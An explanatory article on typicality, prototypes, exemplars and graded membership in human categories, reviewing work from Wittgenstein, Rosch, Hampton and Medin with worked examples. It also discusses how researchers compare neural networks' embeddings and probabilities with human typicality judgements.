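# Typicality, prototypes and exemplars in human categories, and how well neural models match them

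## Human categories, and how they are compared with a model's

People sort things into categories such as bird, furniture and game. Psychologists use the term typicality for how good an example of its category people judge an item to be. Most people find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, although they know that both are birds. With a bat, some people are unsure which category it belongs to, because it flies as birds do but biologists class it as a mammal. Some theorists hold that an item can belong to a category to a degree, which is called graded membership. Typicality and graded membership need separate names because a penguin can be an atypical bird and still be fully a bird.

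Neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers, also sort pictures and words into categories. An ordinary test checks whether a network labels the robin and the penguin as birds and the bat as a mammal. A network could get every label right and still treat the penguin as the best example of a bird, or classify the bat as a mammal at least as confidently as it does a dog. Whether that would be a fault depends on what human categories are like, and it would not be one under the oldest account of them.

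### The classical view and Wittgenstein's games

Lupyan (2026), in *Categorization*, traces the classical view of categories back to Plato and Aristotle. In this view, a category has a definition, which is a list of conditions that are each necessary (every member meets them) and together sufficient (anything that meets them all is a member). The stock example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. Early researchers who studied concepts in the laboratory assumed this view. They made up categories such as "all red triangles" and timed how long people took to discover the rule.

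According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), much of the view's appeal was that one list of conditions could explain learning, categorisation and reference. A child acquires the concept of a bachelor by putting the conditions together and recognises a bachelor by checking them off, and the word refers to whatever in fact meets them.

However, a definition does not allow for better and worse members. Each bird, as Lupyan puts it, "either meets the relevant criteria or does not". A defender of definitions can reply that a penguin is as much a bird as a robin and seems less typical for some other reason. This reply is consistent, but it leaves the difference in typicality unexplained.

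The more basic problem is that definitions are hard to find. The psychologist Gregory Murphy, in Noba's online textbook chapter *Categories and Concepts*, considers defining a dog as "a four-legged animal that barks". But some dogs have three legs, and Murphy knew one that lost her bark with age, though everyone still considered her a dog. All dogs breathe and have blood, but so do people. Even "bachelor" is hard to define, since "unmarried male" also describes a five-year-old boy and the Pope. Goldstone, Kersten and Carvalho, in *Categorization and Concepts*, note that one can require that a bachelor be an adult, but that the definition would need endless further changes.

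In *Philosophical Investigations*, the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein (1953) used the word "game" to make the best-known case against definitions. He told readers to look at whether games have something in common rather than assume that they must. Chess has winners and losers, but patience has no opponent, and a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it is not competing. Tennis and chess both take skill, but of different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has almost none of the other features. Wittgenstein found a network of overlapping similarities, like those of build, features and gait among relatives, and called them family resemblances. He compared such a concept to a thread, which is strong because many fibres overlap and not because any one fibre runs its whole length. He considered the objection that games do share something, since each has at least one of the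 features on the list, and dismissed it as playing with words.

Wittgenstein also argued that the word "game" has no fixed boundary and that people use it perfectly well without one. Someone can draw a boundary for a special purpose, but it will not be one that everybody already had in mind. Similarly, if someone in a city square points and says "Stand roughly there", the instruction works even though it marks out no exact area.

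On Lupyan's reading, Wittgenstein's point in these remarks was that people who use a category impose a definition that suits their goals at the time. Lupyan warns that Wittgenstein was not proposing a new test of membership, under which a thing is a game if it shares enough features with other games.

A family resemblance does not guarantee that some members will be better examples than others. The psychologists Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, represented the idea with four items that have the features AB, BC, CD and DE. No letter occurs in all four, and AB has nothing in common with DE. The two middle items are more central in the sense that each overlaps with two others, while the end items overlap with only one. But four items with the features ABC, BCD, ACD and ABD also have no letter common to all, and every item shares exactly two features with every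 other, so none is more central than the rest. Researchers therefore have to study people to find out whether real categories have a centre.

### Prototypes, exemplars and background knowledge

Rosch took up that question in the 1970s by asking people how well each item fitted their idea of the category. Their ratings give a typicality gradient, an ordering of the members from most to least typical. Rosch and Mervis proposed that an item is more typical the more features it shares with other members of its category and the fewer it shares with members of other categories. The tradition that grew out of this work holds that people represent a category by a prototype, a single summary of it. One can picture this summary as a list of weighted features. For birds, wings and feathers have high weights, eating worms has a lower one, and living in Antarctica has a very low but nonzero one. The robin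 matches the features with high weights, while the penguin misses several of them.

"Summary" can mean two things, and Goldstone and colleagues illustrate the difference with lizards. Suppose that someone has seen four, with tails of 3, 3, 3 and 7 inches. If the prototype records the most common value, its tail is 3 inches long; if it records the average, 4. The average suits patterns of dots on a screen, where one can literally average the positions. It suits birds less well, because robins, as Lupyan remarks, are very typical birds but "hardly average". (To confuse matters, Rosch and Mervis also use "prototype" for the clearest members themselves, so that a robin would be one.)

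Douglas Medin led the second tradition, which does without a summary of the category. Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new thing by its similarity to exemplars, the individual members of the category that they remember. On this account, a person who sees an unfamiliar bird recalls similar birds and applies the label stored with them. A robin seems typical because it resembles many remembered birds, even if the person has never worked out what birds are like in general. Medin and Schaffer claimed that people do not use general knowledge about categories in this judgement, though they did not deny that people have such knowledge. They also allowed for incomplete memories, since a learner who attends only to colour may remember little about shape.

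Murphy and Medin started a third line of work in 1985, objecting that both accounts treat features as given. In their example, a man jumps into a swimming pool fully clothed, and onlookers conclude that he is drunk. Jumping into pools fully clothed is surely not on anyone's list of the features of drunk people, and few onlookers will remember similar cases. They classify the man as drunk because drunkenness would explain what he did. Such background knowledge also affects which similarities count, which a list of features or a set of memories alone does not specify.

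Many researchers now accept that people use all of these, in different mixtures on different occasions. There is therefore probably no single human format to look for inside a network, and a comparison between networks and people has to start from judgements.

### Embeddings, probabilities and rankings

Researchers can compare those judgements with two kinds of numbers from a network. The first is the embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents a word or an image. An embedding commonly contains hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the network learns in training and which mean little individually. For words, the training relies on what linguists call the distributional hypothesis. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, in its entry on concepts, explains this as the idea that one can tell a word's meaning from the words that tend to occur near it. Words that occur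 in similar contexts end up with similar embeddings.

Researchers usually measure how similar two embeddings are by their cosine similarity. One treats each list as an arrow from the origin and asks how closely the two arrows point in the same direction. For embeddings a and b with two numbers each,

cosine(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂) / (length of a × length of b).

Suppose that "bird" is the arrow (4, 3), "robin" is (3, 4), "penguin" is (0, 5) and "bat" is (−3, 4). All four arrows have length 5, so the cosine between "bird" and "robin" is (4×3 + 3×4)/25, or 0.96. The cosine with "bird" is 15/25, or 0.60, for "penguin" and 0 for "bat", whose arrow is at right angles to that of "bird". Doubling the robin's numbers to (6, 8) would change nothing, because the cosine does not depend on length. An investigator who treats these cosines as typicality scores would report that this toy model ranks the robin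 above the penguin, as people do. This assumes that the cosine, which measures how similarly two words are used, also measures how good an example one is of the other, and it may not.

The second kind of number is a probability. A language model is a network that predicts text. Given the words "A penguin is a", it computes a score for every item in its vocabulary (whole words and pieces of words) and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Researchers can then compare the probability of "bird" after "A robin is a" with its probability after "A penguin is a". A lower probability for the penguin may have little to do with typicality, though, because "flightless" is also a natural next word there, and any probability the model gives it leaves less for "bird".

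An image classifier does much the same with a fixed list of labels. Suppose the labels are bird, fish and mammal, and a photograph of a penguin gets the scores 2, 1 and 0. The usual way to convert these scores to probabilities is to raise the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, giving 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and divide each result by their total, giving 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Each probability depends on the other labels in the list, so the 0.67 does not mean that the penguin is two-thirds of a bird. If "fish" is removed, the probability of "bird" rises to 0.88, even though the photograph and the remaining scores are the same.

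Human ratings might run from 1 to 7, and cosines from −1 to 1, so investigators often compare only the order of the items. The Spearman correlation, written ρ, measures the agreement between two rank orders. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. To compute it when there are no ties, one takes the difference d between each item's two ranks, squares the differences and adds them up. For ten items,

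ρ = 1 − (sum of d²) / 165.

The table shows an invented human ranking of ten birds beside three invented model rankings.

| Rank | People | Model with ρ = 0.70 | Model with ρ = 0.39 | Model with ρ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | robin | sparrow | crow | robin |
| 2 | sparrow | robin | robin | eagle |
| 3 | blue jay | owl | duck | duck |
| 4 | crow | eagle | sparrow | penguin |
| 5 | pigeon | pigeon | penguin | sparrow |
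| 6 | eagle | crow | pigeon | crow |
| 7 | owl | blue jay | eagle | owl |
| 8 | duck | penguin | blue jay | blue jay |
| 9 | ostrich | ostrich | ostrich | pigeon |
| 10 | penguin | duck | owl | ostrich |

When ρ is 0.70, the two ends of the list are in good order and the middle is shuffled. At about 0.4, some agreement is still visible, but the penguin ranks above the pigeon and the blue jay is eighth. At 0.20, a reader who did not know the number would have trouble seeing any agreement, even though the model ranks the robin first. Very different mistakes can also produce the same value. If a model copied the human order exactly, except that it moved the penguin from last place to first, ρ would be 0.45. That is higher than the value for the third ranking, which is moderately wrong almost everywhere, although many people would find the penguin error stranger.

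### All-or-none labels

These comparisons matter to people who build models because of how they usually label training data. Each picture used to train an image classifier typically carries one label, so the training target for a bird is 1 for "bird" and 0 for everything else, whether the picture shows a robin or a penguin. This labeling in effect follows the classical view. If a classifier still develops a typicality gradient that resembles the human one, the gradient must come from something other than the labels, most likely the similarities among the pictures. A language model has another possible source, because it trains on text by people who wrote with their own uneven categories in mind.

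Sometimes an all-or-none label is the right one. A program that counts birds for a wildlife survey has to count a penguin as one whole bird, and its builder is drawing a boundary for a special purpose, as Wittgenstein allowed. But in conversation, as Murphy observes in his Noba chapter, someone who hears "There's a bird in my yard" will imagine something small and robin-like, not an eagle or a turkey. A language model that treated all birds as equally typical could apply the definition correctly but would miss what the speaker most likely meant.

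## Ratings of typicality and membership

Rosch published a first set of typicality ratings in 1973, for six members of each of eight categories. *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories* (Rosch, 1975) reported ratings for 50 to 60 members of each of ten categories. To avoid choosing convenient categories, she started from the concrete nouns that occur at least ten times in a standard sample of written English and looked for categories with at least five such members. She dropped seven of the 17 categories that qualified, for reasons such as cutting across many other categories, as food does. The remaining ten were fruit, bird, vehicle, vegetable, sport, tool, toy, furniture, weapon and clothing.

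Rosch analysed rating forms from 209 students. She asked them to imagine a true red and then an orangish or purplish one, which they might still call red although it is a worse example. She also described a retriever as a very "doggy dog" and a Pekinese as a less doggy one, and pointed out that someone could prefer to own a Pekinese and still see this. The students then rated each item from 1, for a very good example, to 7, for an item that fits the category very poorly "or is not a member at all". A student could therefore give a 7 either to an item they considered bad furniture or to one they did not consider furniture.

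The mean ratings were stable. When Rosch split the raters into two random halves, the halves' mean ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category. The correlation between students from the west and east coasts of the United States was 0.92 or higher. Six of the categories had also been in the 1973 study, and in each the six original items kept the same order, although the list now had 50 or more items.

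The ratings also predict how people perform in other tasks. Rosch found in 1973 that her ratings predicted how long people took in a verification task, in which they judge as fast as they can whether a sentence such as "A robin is a bird" is true. People asked to name members of a category also tend to name typical ones first. Uyeda and Mandler (1980) report in *Prototypicality norms for 28 semantic categories* that Rosch found this even when she controlled for how often people come across the items.

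Other experiments in Rosch's 1975 paper tested what people have in mind when they hear a category's name. She gave the name two seconds before a pair of words or pictures, and people decided whether the two items belonged to the same category. The name can speed up a response only if it supplies information that the response needs. With colours, she had already found that hearing "red" sped up responses to pairs of good reds and slowed down responses to pairs of poor reds. This happened only if the name came before the pair, so people must have prepared for something that resembled a good red more than a poor one. Pairs of identical words or pictures from categories such as furniture gave a very similar result. The effect disappeared when she told people to judge only whether the two items were physically identical, so what people prepare depends on the task.

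### Counting shared attributes

Rosch and Mervis devised a score for family resemblance to explain where these gradients come from. They used 20 items from each of six categories and recruited 400 students. Each student had 90 seconds per item to list the attributes of six items, one from each category, so 20 students described each item. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and credited an attribute to any item that obviously had it, even if none of the 20 students had mentioned it. The judges could not add attributes of their own.

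Each attribute gets a weight equal to the number of items in the category that have it, and an item's score is the sum of the weights of its attributes. With a category of three birds and four attributes, the calculation looks like this:

| Attribute | Robin | Sparrow | Penguin | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| has feathers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| flies | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| sings | 2 | 2 | – | 2 |
| swims | – | – | 1 | 1 |
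| **Score** | **7** | **7** | **4** | |

The penguin scores lower mainly because it lacks two attributes that the other birds share. Swimming adds only one point to its score, since no other bird in the table swims. Part of the gap is due to the robin having three attributes and the penguin two, but the number of attributes mattered little in the real data. Students listed about the same number for every item, and typical items scored higher because they shared more of their attributes with other members.

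The score assumes that an attribute's weight rises by the same amount whether the number of items that have it goes from 1 to 2 or from 18 to 19. There was no particular reason to believe this, so Rosch and Mervis also computed a version that adds up the natural logarithms of the weights. In the toy table, the robin then gets 1.10 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 2.48. The penguin gets 1.10, because swimming has a weight of 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. The two versions gave almost the same ranking of the real items.

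They compared the scores with Rosch's typicality ratings. The table gives the Spearman correlations for the simple score, and the number of attributes shared by the five most typical items and by the five least typical.

| Category | ρ with typicality | Shared by the five most typical | Shared by the five least typical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 0.88 | 13 | 2 |
| Vehicle | 0.92 | 36 | 2 |
| Fruit | 0.85 | 16 | 0 |
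| Weapon | 0.94 | 9 | 0 |
| Vegetable | 0.84 | 3 | 0 |
| Clothing | 0.91 | 21 | 0 |

These correlations are very high. The lists also supported Wittgenstein's observation about games. In two of the six categories, no attribute applied to all 20 items, and in the other four only one did. In three of those four, the shared attribute also applied to many things outside the category, as "you eat it" does for fruit.

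The last two columns suggest why people nevertheless feel sure that all furniture must have something in common, a reaction Rosch and Mervis met from both their subjects and audiences. The five most typical items were chair, sofa, table, dresser and desk, which share 13 attributes. If people think of these when they hear "furniture", they will get the impression of a common core and not notice that clocks, pictures, closets, vases and telephones share hardly any attributes.

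A related study used similarity ratings instead of attribute lists. Fifteen people per category rated how similar every pair of items was, and the researchers used these ratings to map the items in a space where similar ones lie close together. In the five categories tested, items with high family resemblance lay near the centre (correlations of 0.89 to 0.95), as did the category's name. This makes it reasonable to look for typicality in a network's embeddings, which also represent similarity by position.

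Rosch and Mervis had also predicted that typical members would have little in common with other categories. They tested this indirectly for categories such as furniture and fruit, because students gave no consistent answer when asked what a thing might be if it was not furniture. Another 400 students wrote down three categories for each item. The more typical an item was, the more its own category dominated the answers, with correlations from 0.67 for vegetables to 0.83 for furniture. Rosch and Mervis tested the prediction directly for everyday categories. Among 15 pictures of chairs, the more typical ones shared fewer attributes with sofas, stools and cushions (a correlation of −0.67). Among 15 pictures of cars, the more typical ones shared fewer attributes with trucks, buses and motorcycles (−0.86).

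All of these results are correlations, and researchers can't change a real animal's features to see whether its typicality rating changes. Rosch and Mervis therefore made up categories of letter strings. One consisted of JXPHM, XPHMQ, PHMQB, HMQBL, MQBLF and QBLFS, where each string drops a letter of the one before and adds a new one. By the same scoring method, the two middle strings get 21 points and the two at the ends get 15. Students saw the letters of each string in scrambled order and learned to tell the category from another that shared no letters with it. They averaged 2.8 errors on each middle string and 5.5 on each end string. After practice, they classified the middle strings in 560 milliseconds and the end strings in 692, and they judged the middle ones more typical. When every string in a category had the same score, no such differences appeared.

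A final experiment added a second category that shared some letters with the strings that had equal scores. Students made 12.6 errors on the strings that shared the most letters with the second category and 7.1 on those that shared the fewest, and they ranked the overlapping strings as much worse examples. So, at least with letter strings, items can be more typical either because they share more features with their own category or because they share fewer with other categories.

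It is less clear that real objects have separate features of this kind. Rosch and Mervis themselves allowed that discrete attributes might be "an analytic myth", because people may understand an attribute differently depending on the object it belongs to. Besides family resemblance, ratings of weapons and vehicles also depend on how well the object does its job.

### Borderline members

The bottom of Rosch's scale covered both bad members and non-members, so her ratings cannot show where a category ends. In *Natural categories*, McCloskey and Glucksberg (1978) instead asked 30 Princeton students to decide, for 540 pairs such as apple and fruit, whether the first was a member of the second. The students repeated the task some weeks later, and 24 other students rated the same pairs for typicality.

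In McCloskey and Glucksberg's study, students agreed that a chair is furniture and that a cucumber is not, and they gave the same answers in both sessions. They disagreed about items of intermediate typicality, such as bookends, and a student who said in one session that bookends are furniture often said in the other that they are not. McCloskey and Glucksberg concluded that natural categories have no clear boundaries.

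The psychologist James Hampton had similar results. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, his subjects only just accepted sinks as kitchen utensils and seaweed as a vegetable, and only just rejected sponges as kitchen utensils and tomatoes as vegetables. Such borderline cases should be rare if people apply definitions, but Hampton found a continuum from members to non-members with no obvious break.

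The percentage of people who say that something belongs to a category does not by itself show its degree of membership. *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness* (Hampton, 2007) illustrates this with chess. If 60% of people say chess is a sport, each person may be unsure and have a 60% chance of saying yes on any given day, or 60% may firmly believe that it is a sport and 40% that it is not. McCloskey and Glucksberg's second session helps distinguish these explanations. Firm believers would have given the same answers in both sessions, while people who were all equally unsure would have contradicted themselves as often as they contradicted one another. Students did change some answers, but less often than they disagreed with other students, so both explanations are partly right.

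Some of the lasting disagreement has a pattern. In *When Intensions Do not Map Onto Extensions*, Hampton and Passanisi (2015) describe a study in which Steven Verheyen and Gert Storms analysed individual decisions in eight categories. In five of the categories, they could predict the answers better by dividing people into groups that ordered the items differently. For sports, one group accepted darts, chess and billiards about 80% of the time but hiking only 40%, and the other group did the reverse. Averaging the two groups would make all four look like borderline sports, though neither group sees them that way.

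### Odd numbers and the threshold

By the early 1980s, many psychologists took graded ratings as a sign that a category has a family resemblance structure and no definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983), in *What some concepts might not be*, checked this by running Rosch's tests on categories that do have definitions. They used odd number, even number, female and plane geometry figure, along with fruit, vegetable, sport and vehicle.

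The defined categories showed the same pattern as the others. People gave graded ratings to odd numbers, and they verified statements about the better examples faster. In a third experiment, Armstrong and colleagues first asked new subjects whether membership in each category was a matter of degree. The subjects judged that categories such as odd number were well defined, but still rated some odd numbers as better examples than others. These judgments are consistent, because someone can feel that 3 is a better odd number than 447 and still know that both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 2.

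If a well-defined category such as odd numbers produces a gradient in typicality ratings, then the gradient for birds does not show that birds lack a definition or that some birds are only partly birds. Armstrong and colleagues sketched a theory in which a concept has a core that determines membership and a procedure for recognising members quickly. The gradient would come from the recognition procedure. On this theory, two categories could have the same ratings even if their cores had nothing in common.

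In a related argument, Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith concluded that typicality and degree of membership must have different psychological sources, because a penguin is less typical than a robin but just as fully a bird. Hampton accepted that the two measures differ but denied that they must have different sources. A teacher who marks essays on a continuous scale can use the same marks to decide who passes. Two students may both pass although one has a much higher mark, and this does not imply that the teacher assessed them in two unrelated ways.

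In Hampton's threshold model, both judgements depend on how similar an item is to the category. Typicality keeps rising as similarity rises. Membership stays at 0 until similarity reaches a lower bound L, climbs through a borderline region, and stays at 1 above an upper bound H. One version that Hampton gives for the membership M of an item with similarity S is:

- M = 0 when S is below L
- M = 2 × [(S − L) / (H − L)]² in the lower half of the borderline region
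- M = 1 − 2 × [(H − S) / (H − L)]² in the upper half
- M = 1 when S is above H

Suppose that L is 3, H is 7, and people rate similarity to furniture as 9 for a chair, 8 for a lamp, 5 for bookends and 1 for a cucumber. The chair is then more typical than the lamp, but both have a membership of 1. The bookends have a membership of 0.5, an item with a similarity of 6 would have 0.88, and the cucumber has 0.

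The flat stretches at the two ends allow similarity to vary without changing membership. A mountain is a physical object, as furniture is, so it is slightly more similar to furniture than the smell of roses is. If every difference in similarity changed the degree of membership, a mountain would have to be furniture to some tiny degree, and Hampton thinks most people would refuse to say so.

Hampton tested the model on 482 items in 17 of McCloskey and Glucksberg's categories. When he plotted the proportion of people who accepted an item against its mean typicality, the points followed an S-shaped curve, as the model predicts. Different students made the two kinds of judgement, so the match cannot have come from people trying to be consistent with their own ratings.

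Some items did not lie on the curve. Hampton, in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories* (1998), traced part of the misfit to typicality ratings that reflected how unfamiliar an item was, or what else people associated with it. Other exceptions are more of a problem for the model. Hampton and Passanisi mention that people rate bats as moderately typical birds but very rarely accept them as birds, and that people judge whales and dolphins as fish in much the same way. In these cases, people seem to rely on something they have learned about biology rather than on similarity.

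Odd numbers fit the model even less well. 448 is closer in size to 447 than 3 is, but it still isn't odd. Hampton (2024), in *Varieties of Natural Concepts*, now holds that some concepts are based on similarity and others have definitions, including logical, mathematical and legal ones. To convict someone of receiving stolen goods, for example, an English jury must find that the accused had the property, that it had been stolen, and that the accused knew this. A word can also have a strict meaning for officials and a loose one for everybody else. "Vehicle" is probably such a word, since the law has to settle what people may drive on a public road.

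For a category like furniture, the evidence supports Hampton's view. People's yes-or-no decisions about membership follow typicality closely, with no sign of a separate core. Armstrong and colleagues are right that odd numbers have such a core, and at least partly right about birds. A network could therefore reproduce people's typicality ratings for birds and still wrongly classify a bat as a bird.

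### Rating norms and production norms

Most researchers who test a model take human judgements from category norms, which are published tables of such data, rather than collecting new ones. One kind, rating norms like Rosch's, gives the average typicality of each item. The other, production norms, gives the number of people who named each item when asked to list members of a category. The best-known early production norms are by William Battig and William Montague, who covered 56 categories in 1969. Rosch chose the items for her ratings from these norms, and Rosch, Mervis and colleagues (1976) used them to choose the objects they studied in *Basic Objects in Natural Categories*.

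Uyeda and Mandler made it possible to compare the two kinds on a larger scale. They had 50 students rate 30 words in each of 28 categories. As furniture, a chair averaged 1.24 on the seven-point scale, a lamp 2.98, a piano 3.98 and a picture 5.32. A tomato averaged 5.28 as a fruit and 3.28 as a vegetable.

On average, typicality correlated with the production counts at only 0.55. The correlation was 0.87 for countries, 0.60 for birds and 0.06 for toys, so how often people named a toy was almost unrelated to how good an example they judged it to be. Uyeda and Mandler suggest that people tend to name what they meet most often, and that frequent exposure also makes an item seem a somewhat better example. But the two measures are clearly different, since in all 28 categories the correlation between them was lower than the correlation between the ratings from two halves of the typicality raters.

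How often a word occurs in print is an even worse guide, with an average correlation of 0.20. One reason is that a frequency count combines all the meanings of a word, so uses of "orange" for the colour add to the total for the fruit. This matters for models that learn from text, because their training text also contains "orange" in all its meanings.

Production norms can affect rating norms too. Uyeda and Mandler took the first 30 items in each of Battig and Montague's lists. Their bird list includes neither the penguin nor the ostrich, and its lowest-rated bird is the vulture, at 4.74. A model could do well on this list without being tested on the birds that philosophers and psychologists discuss most.

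### Agreement between raters and within them

In 1987 the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou pointed out that people differ a good deal in their judgements, despite Rosch's correlations of 0.97. As Hampton and Passanisi summarise his findings, average ratings can be reliable at above 0.90 while the ratings of any two individuals typically correlate at only 0.3 to 0.6. When the same person rates the items twice, the two sets of ratings correlate at around 0.8.

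There is no contradiction between these figures. If each person's ratings are a mixture of a shared ordering and individual quirks, the quirks largely cancel out in an average. When two people correlate at r, the averages of two groups of n people should correlate at

n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r).

Each half of Rosch's sample had about 104 people. Even if the ratings of any two people correlated at only 0.3, the formula would give a correlation of 31.2/31.9, or 0.98, between the two halves' averages, which is what she found. Her figure shows that another large group of similar students would produce nearly the same averages, but it is a poor measure of how far two students agree. The formula also implies that one person's ratings should correlate with the average of a very large group at the square root of the correlation between two people, which is between 0.55 and 0.77 for Barsalou's range.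 A model that correlates at 0.8 with such an average is closer to it than a typical rater is.

People's ratings agree with their own earlier ratings at about 0.8 but with other people's at only 0.3 to 0.6, so the differences between people are not all noise. People have their own versions of a category and keep them for some time. The same pattern appears when people name members of a category. Francis Bellezza had people list members twice, a week apart, and their lists matched their own earlier ones at 0.69 and other people's at 0.44.

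Hampton and Passanisi tested whether these personal versions follow from what people think is important about a category. If they do, two people who rate the same birds as typical should also agree on how much flying and singing matter. In five samples, pairs of people with similar typicality ratings were not especially alike in how they weighted the features. Rosch and Mervis's strong correlations hold for averages over many people, but they do not seem to carry over to the differences between individuals.

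Rank orders are less stable than ratings, because small changes in closely spaced ratings can move an item several places. In Uyeda and Mandler's data, the average correlation between two halves of the raters was 0.98 for mean ratings but 0.90 for ranks. The rank correlation was 0.97 for clothing, 0.78 for birds, and 0.65 for non-alcoholic drinks, whose mean ratings ranged only from 1.78 to 3.94.

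They also compared their rankings with Rosch's for the ten categories that both had used, and the average ρ was 0.87. Birds again had the lowest correlation, 0.66, probably in part because the list had no penguins or ostriches, so most of the birds on it were of middling typicality and hard to rank. A model that ranked those 30 birds with a ρ of 0.66 against either group's ratings would match them as well as the other group of students did.

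## Experiments in which people learn new categories

How typical a robin seems to someone may depend on every bird they have ever seen, and nobody has a record of those. Psychologists therefore study how people form categories by making up new ones and controlling every example a learner sees.

Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people categories of dot patterns in 1968. They started each category from one pattern, its prototype, and made the members by shifting the dots at random. People learned to sort the distorted patterns without seeing the prototypes. In a later test, they classified the prototypes almost as well as the patterns they had practised with, and better than other new patterns. Medin and Schaffer list several later studies with the same result. In some of them, people took another test after several days and had forgotten more about the practised patterns than about the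 prototypes.

Posner and Keele thought that people must remember more than the average of the patterns they see. Remembering only the average is a natural explanation, because the average will be close to the prototype, but it leaves out how much the patterns vary. Zubek and Kuncheva (2018), in *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology*, illustrate the problem with a sphere halfway in size between a basketball and a watermelon. The sphere is more likely to be a watermelon, because watermelons vary in size far more than basketballs do. Someone who remembered only the two average sizes could not work this out.

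### One average or many members

The prototype model and the exemplar model can share the same three formulas. The first gives the distance d between a new item i and something in memory, j:

d = c × [w₁ × |i₁ − j₁| + w₂ × |i₂ − j₂| + …]

Here i₁ and j₁ are the values of the two items on the first feature, such as size. The weights w add up to 1 and show how much attention the person pays to each feature. The number c is the person's sensitivity, which is higher for someone who can tell the items apart easily. Similarity then falls exponentially with distance:

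similarity = e^(−d)

Finally, the probability that the person puts the item in category A rather than B is its relative similarity to A:

P(A) = S_A / (S_A + S_B)

The two models differ in what S_A is. In the prototype model, it is the similarity of the new item to the average of category A. In the exemplar model, it is the sum of the item's similarities to all the stored members of A. This exemplar model is called the generalized context model, and Robert Nosofsky developed it in the 1980s by extending Medin and Schaffer's context model to features that vary continuously.

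Because similarity falls exponentially with distance, the effects of differences between two items multiply. Suppose that items have four two-valued features, that the person attends to them equally, and that c is 4.8. Each mismatch then adds 1.2 to the distance and multiplies the similarity by e^(−1.2), or about 0.3. Items that differ in one, two, three or four features have similarities of about 0.3, 0.09, 0.027 and 0.008. One very close match in memory therefore counts for more than several moderate ones. Medin and Schaffer thought that this suited everyday categories too. A mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but nobody classifies it as one, because a single difference (it is not alive) can bring the whole product close to zero. If people added up the resemblances instead, the mannequin would score fairly high as a person.

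Rosch and others objected that people can hardly store every example they meet and consult them all for each decision. Medin and Schaffer answered the objection about consulting them all. If the chance that a memory comes to mind is proportional to its similarity to the new item, then P(A) is also the probability that the first memory to come to mind belongs to A. A person could use only that memory, and the formula would still predict how often they choose A.

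### The 5-4 design

Most experiments cannot distinguish prototype models from exemplar models, because the item nearest to the category's average usually also resembles the most members. Medin and Schaffer designed a pair of categories in which these are two different items. Category A has five members and category B has four, so researchers call this the 5-4 design. Each item has four features, coded 1 or 0. In one experiment, the features were colour, form, size and number, so 1110 might be one large red triangle and 1010 one large red circle.

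The value 1 is more common in A and 0 in B, so Medin and Schaffer took the prototypes to be 1111 and 0000. The item 1110 differs from A's prototype in one feature, and 1010 in two. Under the prototype model, 1110 should therefore be easier to learn.

The exemplar model predicts the opposite. With a similarity of 0.3 per mismatch, the sums for 1110, taking the members in the order of the table below, are

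- S_A = 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 1.57
- S_B = 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.008 + 0.027 = 0.635

The 1 is the item's similarity to itself. The probability of putting 1110 in the right category is 1.57/2.205, or 0.71. For 1010, the sums are 1.654 and 0.297, and the probability is 0.85. The probability is lower for 1110 because it has two near neighbours in the wrong category (1100 and 0110) and only one in its own, while 1010 has two in its own category and none in the other.

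The table gives both models' probabilities of a correct answer for all nine items, with every mismatch set to 0.3. The last two columns show the mean number of errors people made on each item while learning, first with geometric shapes and then with simple drawings of faces.

| Item | Category | Prototype model | Exemplar model | Errors, shapes | Errors, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1110 | A | 0.92 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
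| 1010 | A | 0.50 | 0.85 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| 1011 | A | 0.92 | 0.90 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 1101 | A | 0.92 | 0.74 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| 0111 | A | 0.92 | 0.74 | 4.5 | 8.2 |
| 1100 | B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| 0110 | B | 0.50 | 0.62 | 5.2 | 12.9 |
| 0001 | B | 0.92 | 0.82 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 0000 | B | 0.99 | 0.88 | 3.1 | 4.4 |

Thirty-two people took part in each experiment. They saw the items one at a time, guessed A or B, and were immediately told whether they were right. With shapes, they made clearly more errors on 1110 than on 1010, as the exemplar model predicts. With faces, they again made more errors on 1110, but the difference was reliable only among the 14 people who mastered the task. All 14 also responded faster to 1010 than to 1110 in a later speed test.

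The exemplar model does well on the other items too. For shapes, the order of its probabilities in the table matches the order of people's errors with a rank correlation of 0.97, against 0.60 for the prototype model. The prototype model does better if it allows for people attending to some features more than others. The second feature, in which 1110 and 1010 differ, is almost useless for telling the categories apart, since three of the five A items and two of the four B items have the value 1. Someone who ignored it would find the two items equally easy. But the prototype model can't make 1010 the easier one with any set of weights. When Medin and Schaffer chose the best weights for each model, the correlations with people's errors for shapes were 0.99 for the exemplar model and 0.81 for a broader family of models that includes the prototype model. For faces, they were 0.95 and 0.88.

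The models' results were much closer to each other on the test after training, in which people also classified the seven combinations they had not yet seen. The correlations were 0.81 and 0.79 for shapes, and 0.92 and 0.89 for faces. The evidence for exemplars from these two experiments therefore comes mainly from the mistakes people made while learning.

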